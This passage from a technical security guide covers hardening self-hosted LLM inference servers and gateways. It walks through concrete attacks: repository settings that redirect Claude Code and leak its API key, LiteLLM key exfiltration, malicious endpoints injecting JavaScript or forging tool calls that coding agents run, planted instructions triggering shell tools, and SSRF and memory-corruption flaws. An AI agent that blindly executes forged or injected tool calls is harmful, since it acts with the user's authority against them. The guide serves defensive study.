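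Separate keys let the operator cancel one person's access without interrupting anyone else. A team that uses LiteLLM for this shouldn't create application keys under an administrator's account. LiteLLM's *Virtual Keys* explains that such a key inherits the owner's role and can manage other users unless the operator restricts it. LiteLLM also has a setting that accepts requests while the key database is unreachable. This keeps the service running during a failure, but it also gives restricted access to callers whose keys the gateway can't verify. LiteLLM's developers recommend the setting only on private networks.

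The team can test the finished barrier in four steps:

1. From outside the company, try to connect to ports 443 and 8000. Neither should answer.
2. From an employee's laptop, send a chat request with a valid key, without a key and with a wrong key. Only the request with the valid key should succeed.
3. With the valid key, request `/invocations` and `/is_paused`. The proxy should reject both. `/is_paused` belongs to the same group as `/pause` but only reports the server's state, so the test can't interrupt anyone's work.
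4. From another machine on the office network, scan all the server's ports over IPv4 and IPv6. Apart from any port that administrators use for remote login, only port 443 should answer.

The operator should repeat these tests after every update, since a new version can open a port or add a route. The tests can't detect harm from an employee with a valid key, who can still send a request that attacks the server process or measure response times to learn about colleagues' prompts.

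## What can go wrong when the endpoint address is configurable?

The controls around a server help only if the application connects to that server. If somebody changes the base URL in the application's settings, prompts and the API key go to a different server, and the application acts on whatever that server returns.

Developers make the base URL configurable so that a user can switch to a local model or a company can send all its requests through a gateway. Some people use relays, which resell access to commercial models. According to *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), they want lower prices, easier payment, or models that are unavailable in their region.

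### Who sets the address?

| Who sets it | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The operator | An environment variable on the application's server | A typing mistake, or an old address that now belongs to somebody else |
| A user | A settings page for adding model servers | Somebody persuades the user to add a hostile server |
| A project file | A settings file in a code repository | The file's author redirects everyone who opens the project |
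| Remote content | A field in a request to a gateway, or a redirect in a reply | A stranger redirects a program that holds other people's keys |

An endpoint address set by the operator adds little risk because the operator already controls the application. Users can reasonably choose where to send their own prompts, but not where to send the operator's keys. An address in a project file is harder to classify because the file sits on the user's disk like the user's own settings, but someone else may have written it.

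### How a repository could redirect Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line coding agent, reads some of its settings from a file inside the project so that everyone on a team gets the same configuration. That file can set environment variables, including `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`, the address where Claude Code sends model requests.

Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), in *Caught in the Hook*, describe how they found the resulting flaw, CVE-2026-21852, at the security company Check Point. They had pointed the variable at their own interception program to study Claude Code's traffic. Requests arrived before they could answer the dialog that asks whether the user trusts the project. An attacker could use this as follows:

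1. The attacker publishes a repository whose settings file contains the address of the attacker's server.
2. A developer downloads the repository and starts Claude Code in it.
3. Claude Code reads the file and sends its opening requests to the attacker. They contain the developer's API key and appear to include file names and recent commit messages.
4. The developer sees the trust dialog. Refusing is too late, because the attacker already has the key.

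HTTPS would not have helped, since the attacker can get a valid certificate for their own domain.

A thief can use a stolen key to run models at the victim's expense. Donenfeld and Vanunu found that the key could also give access to files in an Anthropic workspace, which several developers may share. Anthropic's service does not allow downloads of files that users have uploaded, but it does allow downloads of files made by its code execution tool. The researchers asked Claude to copy an uploaded file with that tool and then downloaded the copy. A thief could also delete the team's files or fill its storage.

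An attacker who doesn't own the repository can propose a useful change to it and include the settings file, which reviewers may check less carefully than code.

Check Point reported the flaw on 28 October 2025, and Anthropic fixed it two months later. NVD's *CVE-2026-21852 Detail*, the US government's record, lists every version of Claude Code before 2.0.65 as affected. Claude Code now sends no requests until the user accepts the trust dialog. By that description, a project can still set the address, but it takes effect only after the user accepts. A developer who accepts without reading the settings could still send a key to a stranger.

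NVD's record gives the vulnerability a moderate severity score of 5.3 out of 10, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-21852* (2026) gives it a moderate 6.3 under an older version of the scale. Both rate the loss of confidentiality as low. That rating seems too lenient for a key that can give access to a whole team's files, though the attacker needs somebody to open the repository.

### How a caller could take a gateway's keys

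OSV's *CVE-2026-84377* (2026) describes a flaw in the LiteLLM gateway that let any user with valid access redirect a call meant for a commercial model by putting an address in the request. LiteLLM then sent the call to that address, along with the operator's stored key for the model's provider. LiteLLM's developers had tried to reject dangerous fields, but their checks missed some fields and didn't look inside others.

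Attackers had already been trying a similar method. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel* reports 2,721 requests to the company's decoys between 7 April and 1 June 2026, nearly all to a route that tests whether a model's settings work. In 2024, LiteLLM's developers had blocked callers from supplying an address at the top level of a request, so the attackers nested the address one level deeper. They gave the name of an environment variable in place of a key, and vulnerable versions replaced the name with the secret stored there.

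Zenity reproduced the theft in its lab, but the captured requests would have worked only on gateways with no master key or with the published example key. Zenity also can't tell from the decoys whether anyone had a real key stolen this way.

Zenity recommends LiteLLM 1.83 or later, where the developers blocked references to environment variables in requests. That advice is now out of date, because CVE-2026-84377 also affects later versions. OSV lists 1.88.6 and 1.96.2 as the fixed versions. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) reports that releases from 1.97.0 onward avoid this flaw and ten others that appeared in a public database on the same day.

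### Making the application call internal addresses

An attacker who controls the base URL may want the application's network access more than its keys. Nette's *SSRF Protection*, documentation for a web framework, explains that a server can reach places the attacker can't, such as its own loopback interface, the private network and cloud services. In server-side request forgery (SSRF), the attacker makes the application send a request to one of these places. An inference server that fetches images carries the same risk.

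A common target is 169.254.169.254, where cloud companies run a metadata service for the machines they rent out. The service can return temporary credentials for the customer's cloud account. Zenity recorded 14 requests intended to make LiteLLM call this address.

The damage depends partly on what the attacker gets back. Some applications include the other server's reply in an error message, which lets the attacker read it. Even without the reply, the difference between an immediate refusal and a timeout can reveal which internal machines exist.

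Nvidia's NemoClaw used `validateEndpointUrl()` to prevent SSRF. NVD's *CVE-2026-24231 Detail* (2026) describes how an attacker could get past it with an address in 0.0.0.0/8, the range of addresses that begin with 0. On Linux, connecting to 0.0.0.0 reaches the machine itself, just as connecting to localhost does.

The attacker could supply the address in a blueprint (a NemoClaw configuration file) or as a command-line option. Somebody who can already type commands on the machine has little need for this flaw, so the more realistic danger is that a user runs a blueprint written by somebody else. INCIBE lists the flaw's severity as 6.3 and the affected versions as those before 0.0.13. In NemoClaw's rebinding flaw, by contrast, the victim's browser made the request.

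The flaw also shows that one missing range is enough to defeat a list of forbidden addresses. A Rust library on docs.rs has a much longer list, which includes an obsolete type of IPv6 address that can contain an IPv4 address.

### Attacking through the reply

Open WebUI is a chat interface that organisations run on their own servers. Its Direct Connections feature lets users add any model server that accepts OpenAI's request format. Simonovich (2026), in *Vulnerability Discovered in Open WebUI Enables Account Takeover and Remote Code Execution*, describes a flaw, CVE-2025-64496, that let such a server take over a user's account:

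1. An administrator turns on Direct Connections, which is off by default.
2. A user adds the attacker's server, perhaps because somebody has recommended it as a free model.
3. The user sends any message. The server replies with a stream of small messages called server-sent events, and one of them has the type "execute" and contains JavaScript.
4. Open WebUI runs the JavaScript in the user's browser with full access to the page.
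5. The script reads the user's login token from the browser's storage and sends it to the attacker.

With the token, the attacker can read the user's chats and documents, including any passwords pasted into a chat. If the user has permission to create tools, the attacker can also take over the server, because an Open WebUI tool is Python code that runs there without a sandbox. Administrators should therefore grant that permission only to people they would allow to run programs on the server.

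Open WebUI 0.6.35 blocks "execute" events from Direct Connections. MITRE's *Open WebUI Affected by an External Model Server (Direct Connections) Code Injection* (2025) gives the last vulnerable version as "0.6.224", which must be a mistake, but it gives the same fixed version. CISA's 13 November 2025 assessment in the same record lists a proof of concept and no real attacks.

Simonovich advises treating compatible endpoints as third-party code. In practice, an application should display replies as text, ignore event types it doesn't need, and keep login tokens in cookies that scripts can't read.

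#### Forged tool calls

An application can be at risk even without a bug in its code, because it is designed to act on tool calls. The endpoint controls the reply, so it can return a correctly formatted call that no model produced. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out that a coding agent runs such a call with the developer's authority.

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 428 routers (28 paid and 400 free), which relay traffic between agents and commercial models. Nine routers inserted malicious code, and 17 used Amazon credentials that the researchers had planted in the traffic. A quick test of a new endpoint would miss two routers that Crosley describes in a summary of the full study: one behaved normally for the first 50 requests, and the other attacked only agents that ran commands without asking, and only in Rust or Go projects.

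Most of these routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, so the result can't be used to estimate how many local endpoints are hostile. It does show that some endpoint operators forge tool calls. The researchers also sent altered calls to four widely used agents, and none checked whether the reply was genuine. Almost all the calls were validly formed when they arrived, though a permission prompt or sandbox could still have stopped them.

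Wu and colleagues found that four of the 20 relays they tested returned tool calls even though the request had disabled tools. None did so when the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later. The cause may have been an error rather than malice, since relays also convert requests between formats. The researchers found no malicious insertions in 3,332 replies, but they used simple, separate requests that would not have triggered attacks on long agent sessions.

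The application therefore has to enforce its own permissions. It should accept only calls to tools it offered in that request, check the arguments, and ask the user before doing anything hard to undo. Liu and colleagues tested a stricter filter that lets shell commands download only from listed domains and install only listed packages. According to Crosley, it blocked every attack in the main test, along with 1% of harmless commands. In a second test, attackers who knew about the filter got past it every time, so a sandbox is still necessary.

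Liu and colleagues want model providers to sign their replies so that an agent can detect changes made in transit. For a local model, the inference server would have to create the signature. The signature would expose a proxy that altered a reply, but a hostile server could sign its own forged calls.

### When the address is right but the server is wrong

An attacker may not need to change the base URL. On Linux and macOS, any account can listen on a port above 1023, and the default ports of all the common inference servers are in that range. If Ollama has crashed or hasn't started yet, another program can take port 11434 and receive the application's next request.

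The name "localhost" is also a risk because it can mean either 127.0.0.1 or the IPv6 address `::1`, so a program listening on one may receive requests meant for a server on the other. Writing 127.0.0.1 in the base URL removes that ambiguity.

Nvidia's *Choose a Local Inference Server* tells users to make sure no other process owns the port before installing one of its vLLM profiles. NemoClaw connects to an existing llama.cpp server only if the server requires authentication and passes what Nvidia calls "cooperative fingerprinting". Such a check should catch an accidental connection to the wrong server, but probably not an impostor that copies llama.cpp's responses. A Unix domain socket is safer if only the server's account can write to the folder containing it. HTTPS also works if other accounts can't read the certificate's private key.

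Somebody who can intercept plain HTTP can change replies as well as read them, and so can forge tool calls without breaking into either machine. A laptop that changes networks may also connect to the wrong server. An address such as `http://192.168.1.20:11434` may lead to the owner's server at home and to a stranger's device in a hotel. If that device accepted the connection, the application would send it prompts. With HTTPS, the application would reject the device. A VPN to the home network also helps, provided the application can't connect when the VPN is off.

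Even the genuine server may not run the model the user asked for, whatever model name it returns. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) gives the example of a provider that advertises a Llama model with 405 billion parameters but serves one with 70 billion, or a heavily quantized copy. A provider may substitute the model for only some requests, which *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls dilution.

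Users can check whether a model has been substituted by comparing many replies with those of a trusted copy. If the model is open-weight, anyone with enough hardware can run that copy. But *API-TAIL* (2026) warns that honest operators run the same model in different ways, so comparing against a single copy can produce false accusations. Results can also change over time. When Wu and colleagues retested 35 combinations of relay and model, seven moved into or out of the suspicious group. On a team server, it is simpler to ask a trusted operator for the model file's hash.

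### Checking a URL before connecting

Suppose a company's application may use one model server, `https://llm.corp.example/v1`, which has the private address 10.20.0.15. The operator records the scheme, host name, port, path and numerical address in an allowlist. Before it sends a prompt, the application checks the configured base URL:

1. It parses the URL with the same parser that its HTTP client uses, because two parsers can disagree about which part is the host name. It rejects anything other than HTTPS and any URL that contains a user name.
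2. It looks up the host name once and collects every IPv4 and IPv6 address in the answer.
3. It compares the host name, port, path and all the addresses with the allowlist. The host name has to match exactly.
4. It connects to the address it has just checked, without a second lookup. It still uses the host name to verify the certificate.
5. It treats any redirect as an error.

| What the application encounters | What it does | Step |
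|---|---|---|
| `https://llm.corp.example/v1`, leading to 10.20.0.15 | Connects | All passed |
| `http://llm.corp.example/v1` | Rejects the unencrypted scheme | 1 |
| `https://llm.corp.example@other.example/v1` | Rejects it, because the text before the @ is a user name and the real host is `other.example` | 1 |
| `https://llm.corp.example.other.example/v1` | Rejects it, because the host only begins with the permitted name | 3 |
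| The correct URL, but the lookup returns 169.254.169.254 | Rejects the address | 3 |
| The correct URL, but its DNS record changes after the check | Connects to 10.20.0.15 as before | 4 |
| A reply that redirects to `http://10.20.0.99/` | Stops with an error | 5 |

Developers often get the fourth step wrong. If the HTTP client looks up the name again after the check, an attacker can use DNS rebinding to return a harmless address for the check and an internal one for the connection. GitLab's *GHSA-xq94-r468-qwgj* (2026) records this flaw in the OpenClaw agent's browser tool. GitLab's *GHSA-8mvx-p2r9-r375* (2026) describes how OpenClaw checked the destination but could then connect through a proxy named in an environment variable. Where a network requires such a proxy, the proxy also has to apply the allowlist, because it may look up the name itself.

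A correct address check may also not cover the whole application. Budibase, a platform for building business software, had a central function that looked up the hostname, checked every address it resolved to and connected only to a checked one. But DNS rebinding still worked in one of Budibase's integrations, according to a July 2026 advisory in CIRCL's *CWE-918*. Developers should test each feature that opens a connection, including the button that tests a new model's settings.

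### When the real server has a private address

The usual advice for preventing SSRF is to block requests to loopback, private and link-local addresses. This works for a program that only needs public web pages, but it stops an application from reaching a local model server. A strict filter would reject `http://localhost:8000/v1`, the example address in Nvidia's guide to local servers.

The operator may then turn the filter off completely. PromptGate's *SSRF Protection* documents a wildcard setting that does this and warns against using it in production. Listing individual hosts as exceptions is much safer, but PromptGate accepts a listed host without looking up its address. Whoever controls the DNS record for that name can therefore send the application to any internal machine.

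A safer exception specifies both the IP address and the port. An entry for 10.20.0.15 on port 443 allows access to one service on one machine, while an entry for 10.0.0.0/8 allows access to more than 16 million addresses. The port matters on loopback too, because an exception for 127.0.0.1 without a port also covers databases and administration pages on the same machine.

NemoClaw uses sandbox software called OpenShell. According to Nvidia's *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs*, OpenShell blocks agents from loopback and link-local destinations, including the common metadata addresses, even if the operator allows them. Operators can permit other private ranges through the `allowed_ips` field, and Nvidia tells them to treat any change to it as a change to their SSRF protection.

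Who may enter a private address also depends on where the application runs. In a desktop program, "localhost" is the user's computer, so the user can reasonably choose a server there. In a web application that makes requests from its own server, "localhost" is the operator's machine, so users shouldn't be able to enter it. Either way, a project file must not be able to add entries to the allowlist. A firewall rule for outgoing connections adds protection if the application's check fails.

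### Binding each key to one endpoint

Claude Code and LiteLLM both combined a key from one person with an address from another. An application can prevent this by treating the key and its endpoint as a single setting:

1. Store each key with the scheme, host name and port it belongs to, and send it nowhere else. When the base URL changes, leave the key blank until its owner enters one for the new address.
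2. Use a different key for each endpoint. A local server that needs no key should get a meaningless placeholder, never a key for a commercial service.
3. If the key and the address don't match, stop. Don't try another key or another endpoint.
4. Keep the key away from any agent that reads untrusted files or web pages.
5. Replace a key that has gone to the wrong address, even once.
6. Before the first request to a new address, show the user the full address and ask for confirmation. This applies even if the request carries no key, because it still contains the prompt.

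Nvidia's *About Inference Routing* describes a system that follows several of these rules. For a custom endpoint connected directly to a sandbox, OpenShell ties the key to one API, one endpoint and a set of IP addresses. As with the token for NemoClaw's Ollama proxy, the agent never holds the real key, and OpenShell adds it only after checking the destination. If the recorded details are missing or contradictory, NemoClaw stops instead of falling back to a shared route. However, if a legitimate server moves to a new address, connections to it will also fail until the operator updates the record.

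## What can a request or model file do to the server itself?

An application with a valid key can still send the server harmful input. The server decodes JSON, images and formatting rules, and it also reads model files, often from publishers the operator knows nothing about. It runs with all the permissions of the account that started it, and its memory holds other users' prompts and often API keys. A bug in the code that processes requests or model files could therefore let a caller who is only allowed to ask questions read other people's data, contact internal machines or run programs.

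*Breaking Local AI Runtimes* (Tokarev and Itach, 2026) notes that llama.cpp is the engine inside Ollama, LM Studio and hundreds of smaller projects. Its core is written in C and C++, where programmers have to check lengths and release memory by hand. A flaw in that core can affect all these programs, while a flaw in llama-server affects only people who run it.

### Model files that declare the wrong size

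A GGUF file begins with a header that lists the model's tensors, the blocks of numbers that make up its weights, and gives the dimensions of each. Anyone can write a header, so a program has to compare these figures with the file's real length. Ollama didn't do so before version 0.17.1. Two researchers at the security company Cyera, Dor Attias and Ofek Itach, found the flaw, CVE-2026-7482. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) describes the attack:

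1. The attacker uploads a small GGUF file whose header declares a tensor of a million numbers, although the file contains only a fraction of them.
2. The attacker asks Ollama to create a model from the file and convert its weights to a different precision.
3. Ollama multiplies the declared dimensions to work out how many numbers to convert. It passes the end of the file's data and continues into whatever the process has stored next in memory.
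4. Ollama saves the result as a new model, which now contains a copy of that memory.
5. The attacker has Ollama push the model to a registry the attacker controls.

Many conversions would garble the copied memory, but Cyera found one that keeps it readable. In the demonstration, three people were chatting with a Llama 3.1 model on the server. The stolen memory contained users' prompts, system prompts and the machine's environment variables. If a coding agent uses the server, the output of its tools passes through the same memory.

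Ollama's server is written in Go, which normally stops a program before it reads past the end of a buffer. The conversion code used Go's `unsafe` package, which removes that protection. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), version 0.17.1 checks that each tensor fits inside the file and rechecks the length before converting the tensor.

Ollama usually listens on 127.0.0.1 by default, as MITRE's record confirms, so not every installation is exposed to strangers. Cyera gives the default as 0.0.0.0, which is true of Ollama's container. The attacker needs access to both the create and push functions, so a proxy that forwards only chat requests would block the attack. Someone who converts a malicious file on a private laptop would get a model containing fragments of the laptop's memory, which would stay on the disk unless they published the model.

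#### Two months without a CVE number

Vulnerability scanners and many administrators rely on CVE numbers to learn which versions are unsafe. This flaw had a fix long before it had a number:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 February | Cyera reports the flaw to Ollama |
| 25 February | Ollama confirms it, shares a fix and asks Cyera to request the CVE number |
| 26 February | Cyera proposes a GitHub security advisory as a faster route |
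| 2 March | Cyera asks MITRE for a number |
| 26 April | Cyera still has no number and turns to Echo, another organisation that can assign one |
| 28 April | Echo assigns CVE-2026-7482 |
| 1 May | The record becomes public, by Cyera's account; MITRE's record gives 4 May |

During those two months, an attacker could study the corrected code, while owners had no particular reason to update. Cyera had warned Ollama about this on 26 February. MITRE's slow response caused most of the delay, but Ollama could have published its own advisory in the meantime.

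Jeremy Brown, another researcher, used AI to help find what may be the same flaw. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, published it as CVE-2026-5757. Its *Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* (2026) describes the same missing check, use of `unsafe` and way of getting data out through the push function. CERT/CC notified Ollama on 9 February but could not reach the developers. On 22 April it announced that no patch was available, although Ollama had shared its fix with Cyera eight weeks earlier.

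The two records don't mention each other, and they list different affected versions. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-5757* lists Ollama versions up to 0.13.5, while MITRE lists every version before 0.17.1 for the flaw Cyera found. Versions 0.17.1 and later probably fix both flaws.

#### A newer flaw in the pull function

Ollama's pull function had a path traversal flaw, CVE-2026-103663. In a path traversal, a file name contains directions that lead the program out of the folder it should be using. *Exploited vulnerability* (Torres, 2026) gives 0.35.0 as the fixed version. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, listed the flaw as already exploited on 9 December 2026. Torres had not confirmed those attacks, and the US and EU catalogues of exploited flaws did not list it that day. Updating takes little effort, so owners have little reason to wait for those catalogues to list the flaw.

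No update helps against the poisoned chat templates that Düzgün found on Hugging Face, because the server processes those templates as its developers intended.

### Memory errors in llama-server

Tokarev and Itach, who also work at Cyera, reported ten flaws in llama.cpp. The two most serious are in llama-server and depend on an optional feature. If the operator sets `--sleep-idle-seconds`, the server unloads the model after that many seconds without a request, which frees memory for other models. The code that llama.cpp's developers added for this in December 2025 has a timing error:

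1. A request arrives, and the thread handling it checks that the server is awake.
2. The thread starts reading the request, which takes a while if the request is large.
3. The server's main loop finds the server idle and releases the model's memory.
4. The thread finishes reading and tries to use the model's vocabulary, which was in the memory the server has just released.

Programmers call this a use-after-free. It often just crashes the server, but if other requests have filled the released memory with data the attacker chose, the server treats that data as its own. Tokarev and Itach achieved this on Linux in about one in a hundred attempts. They did not run their own code on the server, which would have required bypassing further defences. The attack is much harder on macOS because of how the system handles released memory.

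The flaws have separate CVE numbers because they affect different routes. CVE-2026-43632 covers routes that a chat-only proxy would block, such as `/tokenize`, but CVE-2026-43631 can still affect a server that accepts only chat requests. Both score 9.2 out of 10 on the newest version of the severity scale and 8.1 on the older one. The lower score seems closer to what the researchers demonstrated.

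On 1 June 2026, Tokarev and Itach checked build b9445 and found five of the ten flaws unpatched, including both of these. They have published their own patches for all five. llama.cpp's build numbers have since passed 12,000, but a newer build doesn't necessarily fix the sleep feature. Operators should leave it off unless they have confirmed the fix in their own build. If a server that uses the feature keeps crashing after idle periods, an attack is one possible cause.

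Some other findings require unusual access. To exploit the memory leak described in OSV's *CVE-2026-43630*, an attacker must be able to write to the folder where llama-server saves its state. Build b8487 fixed the leak. CVE-2026-43629 also involves restoring saved state and was still unpatched in June. Neither should matter on a server where only the operator can write to that folder.

Tokarev and Itach also ran code inside an Android app built on llama.cpp's sample code, which dozens of projects had copied. The llama.cpp project replaced the sample in December 2025, but that did not update the copies. Developers who embed llama.cpp in their own products have to keep up with its fixes themselves.

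#### Requests that exhaust the server

An attacker who only wants to stop the service needs less skill. *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (Faisal, 2026) describes CVE-2026-137057, a flaw in how llama-server handles grammars, which are sets of rules that force the model's output into a certain form, such as valid JSON. Anyone who could send llama-server a request could make it hang and run out of memory. Build b12604 fixed this on 21 November 2026.

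vLLM had a comparable flaw, CVE-2026-116177, in its support for Nemotron-VL, a family of Nvidia models that can read images. Ferris (2026), in *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0*, lists versions 0.10.2 through 0.24.x as affected.

A proxy that forwards only the chat route would not reliably stop either attack, because an ordinary chat request can include a grammar or an image. A login at the proxy would block strangers, but it would not block a colleague or an application that passes on a stranger's input.

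### Addresses that the server fetches

A server that fetches images from addresses in a request can be open to SSRF. LMDeploy, another open-source inference server, had such a flaw in its image loader (CVE-2026-33626). An attack followed about 12.5 hours after the public advisory. Few organisations can test and install an update that quickly, so the firewall rules for outgoing connections need to be in place beforehand. vLLM also has a setting that limits media downloads to domains the operator lists.

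Ollama makes similar requests when it pulls a model. *CVE-2026-85180 lets Ollama model pulls reach internal hosts* describes how a hostile registry can answer a request for part of a model with a redirect to a private address, such as a cloud company's metadata service. Ollama 0.33.2 followed the redirect.

Ollama's developers had already fixed one flaw of this kind, CVE-2026-5530, by adding a check to the code that downloads models. Some models go through a separate downloader, which did not have the check. Version 0.34.2 fixes the flaw in that downloader. Listening only on a loopback address keeps strangers from starting such a pull, but the owner might still pull a model from a hostile registry after reading a recommendation online.

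#### Updates as untrusted input

Ollama's Windows application also downloads its own updates. The Hacker News reports that researchers at the security company Striga found two flaws in how it does this. The application did not check an update's signature before installing it, and it used information from the update server's reply to set the location where it saved the file. Together, the flaws let an attacker who controls the reply place a program in the Windows Startup folder, where it runs at every login.

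The attacker has to change the address from which Ollama gets its updates, or otherwise control the responses to its update requests, which takes much more than sending a prompt. Striga reported the flaws on 27 January 2026 and published them after 90 days without a patch. One of its founders listed versions 0.12.10 through 0.22.0 as vulnerable. The Hacker News passed on the advice to turn off automatic updates and remove Ollama from the Startup folder. Owners who do so have to install new versions by hand to get fixes for the other flaws.

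### Channels between the server's own processes

Developers often treat the channels between a server's processes as private and leave out the checks they would apply to a user's request.

In November 2025, the security company Oligo described a pattern it named ShadowMQ. Several AI projects sent Python objects between processes through ZeroMQ, a messaging library, and decoded them with pickle, Python's built-in format for saved objects. A pickle can contain instructions that Python carries out while loading it, so anyone who could connect to the channel could run code on the server. Oligo found the flaw in Meta's Llama Stack and then found nearly the same lines in other projects, including vLLM and SGLang. Developers had copied the code between projects. Formats that hold only data, such as JSON, don't have this problem.

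The pattern is still appearing in new places, such as LMCache, an add-on that stores prefix caches outside the inference server. Its multiprocess mode decoded messages unsafely. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reports that an unauthenticated attacker could run code through this flaw, CVE-2026-105192, if the operator had set LMCache to listen on an address that other machines could reach, and that no fix existed. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) lists versions from 0.3.9 up to but not including 0.5.6 as affected, which suggests that 0.5.6 has a fix. Operators should confirm that in LMCache's release notes, and keep the port on an isolated network either way.

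#### llama.cpp's RPC server

llama.cpp has a separate program, `rpc-server`, that lets several machines share the work of running one model. It listens on port 50052 and has no login. The main machine sends it descriptions of tensors and instructions for processing them, and a mistake in checking those descriptions can expose the program's memory.

NVD's *CVE-2026-34159 Detail* describes one such mistake. If one field in a tensor's description was zero, the RPC server skipped all its checks on where the tensor was in memory. Anyone who could connect to the port could use this to read and change the program's memory and run code. Build b8492 fixed the mistake.

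Intruder's *CVE-2026-78147* (2026) reproduces a complaint that this fix was too narrow. The developers had started to reject the one bad value, but the same function still accepted other fields unchecked. Somebody reported this on GitHub, but the issue closed automatically after a period without responses. The record has a moderate score of 6.9, so the remaining problem may be less serious than the original.

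A later version of the RPC server had a similar error, CVE-2026-137567. If a tensor had zero elements, the server skipped a bounds check before copying data, which let an attacker overwrite other parts of its memory. The flaw affects builds b11450 through b12657 and was fixed in b12658 on 24 November 2026. Faisal reports that it was the third critical flaw in this component in about five weeks. ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) lists no public exploit.

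These RPC flaws don't affect anyone who runs Ollama or llama-server on one machine and has never started `rpc-server`, so headlines about AI servers exaggerate the flaws' reach. llama.cpp's documentation calls the RPC feature "fragile and insecure" and tells users never to run it on an open network. Even an office network can contain an infected laptop, so operators who need the feature should allow only the participating machines to connect to port 50052.

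### Tools that run on the server

Some servers can give a caller control of the machine even if their code has no flaws. llama-server has optional built-in tools, including one that runs shell commands. If the operator turns that tool on, the model can run commands with the permissions of llama-server's account. A user who can send prompts then has roughly the same power as someone with a login to that machine. Instructions planted in a document the model reads could also trigger a command.

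vLLM's code interpreter, the demonstration tool mentioned earlier, keeps the model's code in a container, away from the server's own files.

On a server with several users, neither feature belongs in the process that answers everyone's requests. The application can run tools in a separate sandbox for each user, while the inference server only produces text. This also makes it clearer whose permissions a command uses.

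### What do the projects count as a vulnerability?

llama.cpp's security policy covers memory errors in the core library and in most of llama-server. It excludes llama-server's web interface, experimental features, features its developers advise against using in untrusted environments, and anything that can only crash or overload the server. It also excludes harm from running an untrusted model outside a sandbox or putting llama-server on an untrusted network. Reporters can still file these problems publicly as ordinary bugs.

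vLLM's policy treats denial of service as a vulnerability of moderate severity. Its developers leave other things to the operator, such as isolating the traffic between machines and restricting the addresses from which the server may fetch images. The difference is smaller in practice than on paper. llama.cpp's policy excludes the grammar flaw that hangs llama-server, but the flaw got a CVE number, and the developers fixed it.

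llama.cpp's security policy covers the folder containing the RPC server's code, but it also advises against running the server on untrusted networks. A maintainer could therefore reasonably decide either way on whether the policy covers a flaw that only a stranger on the network can exploit. The developers fixed the most serious of these flaws regardless.

#### Researchers' complaints and maintainers' reasons

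Tokarev and Itach object that llama.cpp's maintainers closed several of their reports without fixing the flaws. In July 2025, they reported an error in how the library calculates memory sizes. The maintainers closed that report the following January, and the error was still there in June 2026. They closed the report about the sleep feature, from around April, within about a month. MITRE did not assign CVE numbers despite months of reminders, so the researchers went to VulnCheck, which reserved the numbers on 7 May.

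The maintainers' policy explains some of their caution. They are volunteers and ask for at least 90 days to work on a fix. They require a working demonstration with each report and don't accept reports written entirely by AI. These rules are sensible for a small team that has to separate real flaws from guesses.

Those rules don't fully address the complaint. The researchers waited far longer than 90 days, and a use-after-free can look like just a crash until someone investigates further. If maintainers dismiss such a report as denial of service, they may leave open a way to take over the server. Tokarev and Itach don't give the maintainers' reasons for closing the sleep report, so it isn't clear whether that happened here. People who use llama.cpp inside another product also may not see the warnings in its policy.

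### What each flaw requires

| Flaw | What the attacker needs | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| Ollama, CVE-2026-7482 | Access to the create and push functions | 0.17.1 |
| Ollama, CVE-2026-85180 | Access to the pull function, or an owner who pulls from a hostile registry | 0.34.2 |
| Ollama, CVE-2026-103663 | A pull request that exploits the path flaw | 0.35.0 |
| llama-server, CVE-2026-43631 and CVE-2026-43632 | Access to the server, with the sleep feature on | Unpatched in b9445 on 1 June 2026 |
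| llama-server, CVE-2026-137057 | Access to the server | b12604 |
| llama.cpp's RPC server, CVE-2026-34159 | Access to the RPC port | b8492 |
| llama.cpp's RPC server, CVE-2026-137567 | Access to the RPC port | b12658 |
| vLLM, CVE-2026-116177 | Access to the server, with support for Nemotron-VL in use | 0.25.0 |
| LMCache, CVE-2026-105192 | Access to the port, with multiprocess mode on | Probably 0.5.6 |

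A colleague, another container or an application that forwards a stranger's input may have "access" even if the server isn't exposed to the internet. An owner who runs Ollama on loopback and downloads models only from trusted publishers is at little risk from anything in this table, but should still install 0.35.0 or later.

### Isolating the process and its credentials

New flaws will appear after every update, so an operator should also limit what a compromised server can reach. An attacker who takes over the server process gets the permissions of its account and the secrets in its memory. Many people start an inference server from their own account, which gives it access to their documents, saved passwords and any cloud keys stored in environment variables, almost none of which it needs to run a model.

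A better arrangement is to run the server under a separate account without administrator rights, inside a container or virtual machine that holds only the server and its models. The operator passes in only the environment variables the server needs and blocks outgoing connections except to approved addresses.

| Attack | Server under a developer's own account | Isolated server |
|---|---|---|
| Memory leak through a model file | Prompts and the developer's keys go to the attacker | Prompts may leak into a new model, but a blocked connection keeps it on the machine |
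| Code execution | The attacker can read everything the developer can | The attacker gets the models, the current prompts and the server's own key |
| SSRF | The server can contact internal services and may obtain cloud credentials | The server can contact only approved addresses |
| Memory exhaustion | The whole machine may stop responding | The server reaches its memory limit and restarts |

Some common shortcuts undo this protection. A container that can control Docker itself can usually take over the host, and one that shares the developer's home folder can still read the files in it. Outbound rules also have to cover internal addresses, or an attacker inside the company could have Ollama send stolen memory to a machine on the same network. A virtual machine isolates the server from the host more strongly than a container, which shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system.

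If users need to upload their own models, the operator can convert and test each file in a temporary container with no network connection, no keys and no other users. An attacker who exploited an error like CVE-2026-7482 there would find little worth copying. The main server should accept only the finished models, and only from an administrator. Cyera also advises anyone whose vulnerable Ollama server was open to the internet to replace every key it held, since installing the fix doesn't protect secrets an attacker has already copied.

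## Can users of a shared server learn one another's prompts?

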